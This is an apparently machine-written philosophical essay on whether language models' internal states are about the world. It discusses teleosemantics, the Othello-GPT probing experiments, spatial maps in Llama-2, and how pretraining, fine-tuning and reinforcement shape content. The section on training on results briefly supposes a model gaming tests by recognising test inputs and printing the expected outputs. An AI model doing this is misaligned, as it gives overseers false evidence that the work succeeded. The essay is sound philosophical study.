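Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some of a model's states are about the world. Their title adapts Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem" (1990). Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only with other Chinese words. A language model works with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols, but it seems to be in the same position. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between castaways on two islands, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, and starts answering them. Even if the octopus sends "coconut" at the right moments, the word seems to be about coconuts only for the castaways who read it.

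In its final form, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) takes two conditions from teleosemantics. An internal state is about something in the world if:

1. it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes; and
2. it has a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information.

Language models meet the information condition easily. People who have seen coconuts write about them, so what a model learns from their writing depends indirectly on coconuts. Most people know about enriched uranium only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium. Models, however, learn everything secondhand. In a 2026 blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière call this a substantial difference from the biological case.

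The selection condition is harder to meet, because pretraining seems to give a model only the function of predicting tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the model's *proximate* function. They argue that the model may also have *ultimate* functions, which it performs by predicting tokens, much as a heart circulates oxygen by pumping blood.

Their main argument starts from fine-tuning, in which judges commonly compare pairs of answers and a program adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more probable. If the judges care only about accuracy, training preserves states that help the model answer accurately. Accuracy depends on the world, so those states acquire the function of carrying information about the world, and they can have this function even in a model that often gives false answers. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues similarly that rewarding truthfulness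 makes truth part of the standard of correctness for a model's states, which can turn them into beliefs. On this view, a model that has only been pretrained might have representations but no beliefs.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning should determine whether a model's states have content, since it is a marginal procedure and not what makes models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate, since simple organisms can have states with content and an impressive system might have none. This seems right, but it means that models with identical weights can differ in content, like the two fruit networks. They accept that if a pretrained model happened to end up with exactly the weights of a fine-tuned one, its states would still lack any content that the fine-tuned model's states owe to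 fine-tuning.

Their more tentative argument concerns pretraining alone. The error for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With logarithms to base 2, the error is 1 if p is 1/2 and 3 if p is 1/8. An ideal code based on the model's probabilities would use the same number of bits for the token, so a model that predicts text better can also compress it better. The best way to compress text about the world may be to keep track of the world, because there are far more ways of describing facts than facts. Suppose people can describe each of 1,000 facts in any of 500 ways. Memorising every description would take 500,000 items, but storing the facts and the ways of describing them separately would take only 1,500. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that pretraining favours states that track whatever lies behind the text, at least in some limited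 domains.

### The Othello experiments

Their main evidence comes from two 2023 experiments on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A transcript lists only the squares played, not the colour of the disc on each square.

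Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in such transcripts, without giving it the rules. To test whether its activations carried information about the board, they trained 64 *probes*, one for each square. Each probe was a small separate network that used the activations to classify its square as black, white or blank. The probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for a model with random weights. Simpler probes, which only computed weighted sums of the activations, did little better than chance. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that simple probes also worked if they classified each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move.

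A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Nanda's team also changed the activations directly. They altered the pattern for a square from "yours" to "mine" and checked whether the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. Suppose Black opens at d3. Black then has discs on d3, d4, d5 and e4, White has one on e5, and White can legally play c3, c5 or e3. If the disc on e4 were White's, e3 would be illegal, but c2, c4 and c6 would become legal. So if the model relies on its representation of the board, altering the pattern for e4 should make e3 less probable and those three moves more probable. The team found changes of this kind.

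These results are strong evidence that the model uses something that does not appear in any transcript. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the state for e4 has the function of carrying information about e4, and it is in error when it has the "mine" pattern while the disc is Black's. But Othello is a poor test of whether such states are about the world or about text, because the moves and the rules together determine the whole position, whereas no amount of text determines whether the Wall is visible from the Moon. A computer can even generate Othello transcripts without a board, by choosing legal moves at random. A critic can therefore say that the state represents a complicated property of the list of moves.

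Later experiments have extended the result without removing this difficulty. Chen, Yuan and colleagues, in *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, trained a model on pictures of the board as well as lists of moves. It predicted moves better, and irrelevant changes to the input disturbed its internal representations less. But its task was still to predict the next move, so a teleosemanticist has no obvious reason to attribute a new kind of function to its states. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models trained on text can also develop representations that mirror geography and the beliefs of characters in stories, and in some cases researchers have shown that the models use them. Researchers using the same methods have also found incoherent representations and answers that rely on patchy rules of thumb.

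### Maps inside a model

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found representations of space and time in Llama-2 models. If the relations among a model's states for various cities match the relations among the cities themselves, the states form something like a map.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that the states represent the cities only if the model exploits such a match in a way that explains its success at some task. Suppose a model answers questions about which of two cities is further north. If altering its activations for Oslo changed its answers just as moving Oslo on a map would, that would be evidence that the model exploits the match. Activations that placed Oslo south of Rome would then be wrong.

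But since the model receives and produces only text, it isn't obvious that its tasks concern cities. Williams, following Shea, counts an outcome as successful if outcomes of that kind helped to reinforce the behaviour during training. In pretraining, the successful outcome is a correctly predicted token. In fine-tuning, it is often a high score from a *reward model*, a separate network that developers train to stand in for human reviewers. So even if a model contains an accurate map and uses it, training may have rewarded something other than accuracy about cities.

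### Word statistics and human beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses teleosemantics to reach the opposite conclusion to Coelho Mollo and Millière's. It holds that activations in pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, that is, which words tend to occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. The reasoning is probably something like this:

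1. A state represents whatever training selected it for carrying information about.
2. Pretraining changes the weights only according to how well the model predicts the next token.
3. Pretrained states therefore represent the statistics of tokens.
4. Fine-tuning changes the weights according to text and annotations in which people express their beliefs.
5. Fine-tuned states therefore represent what people believe.

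Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept everything here except the two conclusions. All sides agree that the world affects training only through what people write and which answers they prefer. The disagreement is about whether training can still select a state for its relation to the world.

For pretraining, the critics have the better case. When a writer says that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a model reduces its error by predicting those words, and a state that tracked the truth would make the prediction worse. Writers' beliefs explain both this sentence and the many true ones, such as that Paris is the capital of France, whereas the facts the defender appeals to explain only the true ones. Fiction is a further problem for the defender, since a state that stores Sherlock Holmes's address helps to predict text even though no such person lived there. If a Normal explanation should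 cover as many past successes as possible, it will cite what writers say or believe before the facts.

But the critics' conclusion may also be too narrow. If writers' beliefs explain why a state helped to predict their words, perhaps a pretrained state can already be about those beliefs and not just about which words go together. The Othello model's states seem to track the board position that explains which moves are legal, and treating them only as statistics of moves leaves out why they are useful.

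Fine-tuning is more evenly balanced. A fact affects what a judge believes, the judge's belief affects which answer wins, and the winning answer affects the weights, sometimes through a reward model. If a judge wrongly believes that the Wall is visible, training reinforces W just as it would if the belief were true. This suggests that W has the function of matching what judges believe. A defender could reply with Papineau's method for the man and his fridge. Different judges make different mistakes, so what their approvals have in common will often be that the approved answers were true. This reply works for scattered errors, but not for an error that nearly every judge makes.

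The defender can say that W is mistaken, although training reinforced it, only if W belongs to a more general mechanism. If one group of weights helps with factual questions of every kind, and usually succeeded in training because its answers were true, then W might derive its function from that group and be wrong about the Wall even though the judges approved. If the model answers different questions by unrelated rules of thumb, W's function can come only from its own history, in which the judges' approval depended on a false belief. So the incoherence that *Agentic Large Language Models* describes matters to the philosophical argument as well as to engineers. Experiments showing how widely a model uses the same states would help decide what those states are about.

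Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to applying teleosemantics to language models at all. The paper argues that the theory is credible because of how well it fits animals without language, which were selected for behaviour such as feeding and fleeing, whereas training selects models for producing adequate language. On this view a model's selection history "borrows its world-connection from human raters". A frog that snaps at pellets goes hungry whatever anyone thinks, but a model that gives the wrong answer about the Wall is penalised only if a judge knows the answer is wrong.

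Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish how a state came to have content from whether it has any. A schoolchild's thoughts about uranium also depend on other people, and they are still about uranium. This reply shows that a state can have content even if it borrows that content from others. It is less clear that a model borrows in the same way as the child, who has other concepts that came from acting on the world and who may one day discover a teacher's mistake by suffering its consequences.

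Neither side thinks this dispute decides how capable models are. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system could have some kinds of competence about the world, including understanding, without states directed at the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a system's states can be about the world even if the system understands nothing.

### What the words mean

When a model prints "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon", most people would say the sentence is false. Grindrod argues that they could be right even if the model's internal states have no content. He thinks philosophers should apply theories of linguistic rather than mental content to a model's outputs.

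One of the theories he uses is Gareth Evans's 1982 account of names. Evans held that a name gets its reference from people who know the person or thing it names, and that others can use it to refer to the same thing by joining the practice those people maintain. Most speakers use "Aristotle" this way. A model that has picked up a name from human writing may be able to use it in a similar way.

On the other theory, Millikan's, words have proper functions of their own, because people copy them from one another and keep copying them when they are useful to speakers and hearers. "Moon" has survived because it directs people's attention to the Moon. A model prints the word because people used it before, so the printed word is plausibly another copy with the same function. Even when the model prints a new sentence, it reuses existing words and grammar.

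*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues the opposite, because models lack the intentions and beliefs about meaning that speakers have. Since developers train models from start to finish to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs in a model would be about correlations between tokens. An advantage of Grindrod's approach is that a Millikanian need not look for intentions behind each use of a word. But it also makes the outputs poor evidence about the states that produce them. Coelho Mollo and Millière derive the meaning of a model's outputs from the content of its internal states, but if Grindrod is right, the outputs would be true or false even if those states had no content.

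The imagined state W shows how much these views differ about error. The entries are for a case in which most people, including the judges, believe that the Wall is visible.

| View | What W would have to match | Is W in error? |
|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière, if fine-tuning selected W for accuracy | whether the Wall is visible from the Moon | yes |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, after pretraining | how often "yes" follows such questions in text | only if it gets the frequency wrong |
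| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, after fine-tuning | what people believe about the Wall | no |
| Cojocariu | nothing, unless people interpret it | no |
| Grindrod, on linguistic content | left open | left open, but the printed sentence is false |

### Training on results

Developers also train models by reinforcement on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. The reward for these tasks does not depend on what a judge believes about each answer. Suppose a model learns to repair programs, and one of its internal states, L, makes it shorten a loop. If L helped to earn rewards in training because the loops it shortened ran one time too many, it plausibly has the function of indicating loops with that fault. L would then be in error if it were active for a loop without the fault, even if every programmer who looked at the loop thought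 the fault was there.

This removes the judge's beliefs from the explanation, but people still choose the tests, and the training program responds only to whether the repaired program passes them. If none of the tests uses an empty list, training can't distinguish programs that work from programs that work on every list except an empty one. A model might even learn to recognise the test inputs and print the expected results. The state responsible would have led to rewards without indicating whether programs work, so it would be hard to call it mistaken about that.

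Robots have a clearer connection with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss recent models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from images, instructions, and a robot's joint positions and recorded movements. They think that training preserves at least some of these models' states because those states help the robot act successfully. If such a state represents a cup as being on the left when it is on the right, the gripper misses the cup, regardless of what anyone believes about it.

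Connecting a model to a robot or a tool does not have this effect by itself. In SayCan, an earlier system, a language model broke instructions into steps for a robot to carry out, but nobody trained the model further on whether the robot succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the model's states gained no new content from the robot. By the same reasoning, the states of a model that searches the web or runs programs gain new functions only if the results later change its weights, or if some other process selects states for their contribution to those results.

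Tools also make it less clear where to look for the representation. A system may combine a model with a program that calls it repeatedly and a file where the model keeps notes. If a note in the file incorrectly records that a test has passed, the error may be in the note and not in any activation. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components might acquire content through different histories. There is little evidence yet because, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, all the experiments on representations have been done on models alone, without the programs and tools they are used with.

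Coelho Mollo and Millière also suspect that the contents of a model's states, if they have any, may not match human concepts. Training might favour a state that tracks some mixture of what is true, what people say and what earns a reward, and English has no word for that mixture. Researchers who labelled the state "the Wall is visible" would count it as mistaken whenever it departed from their label, even though it might be doing what training selected it to do.
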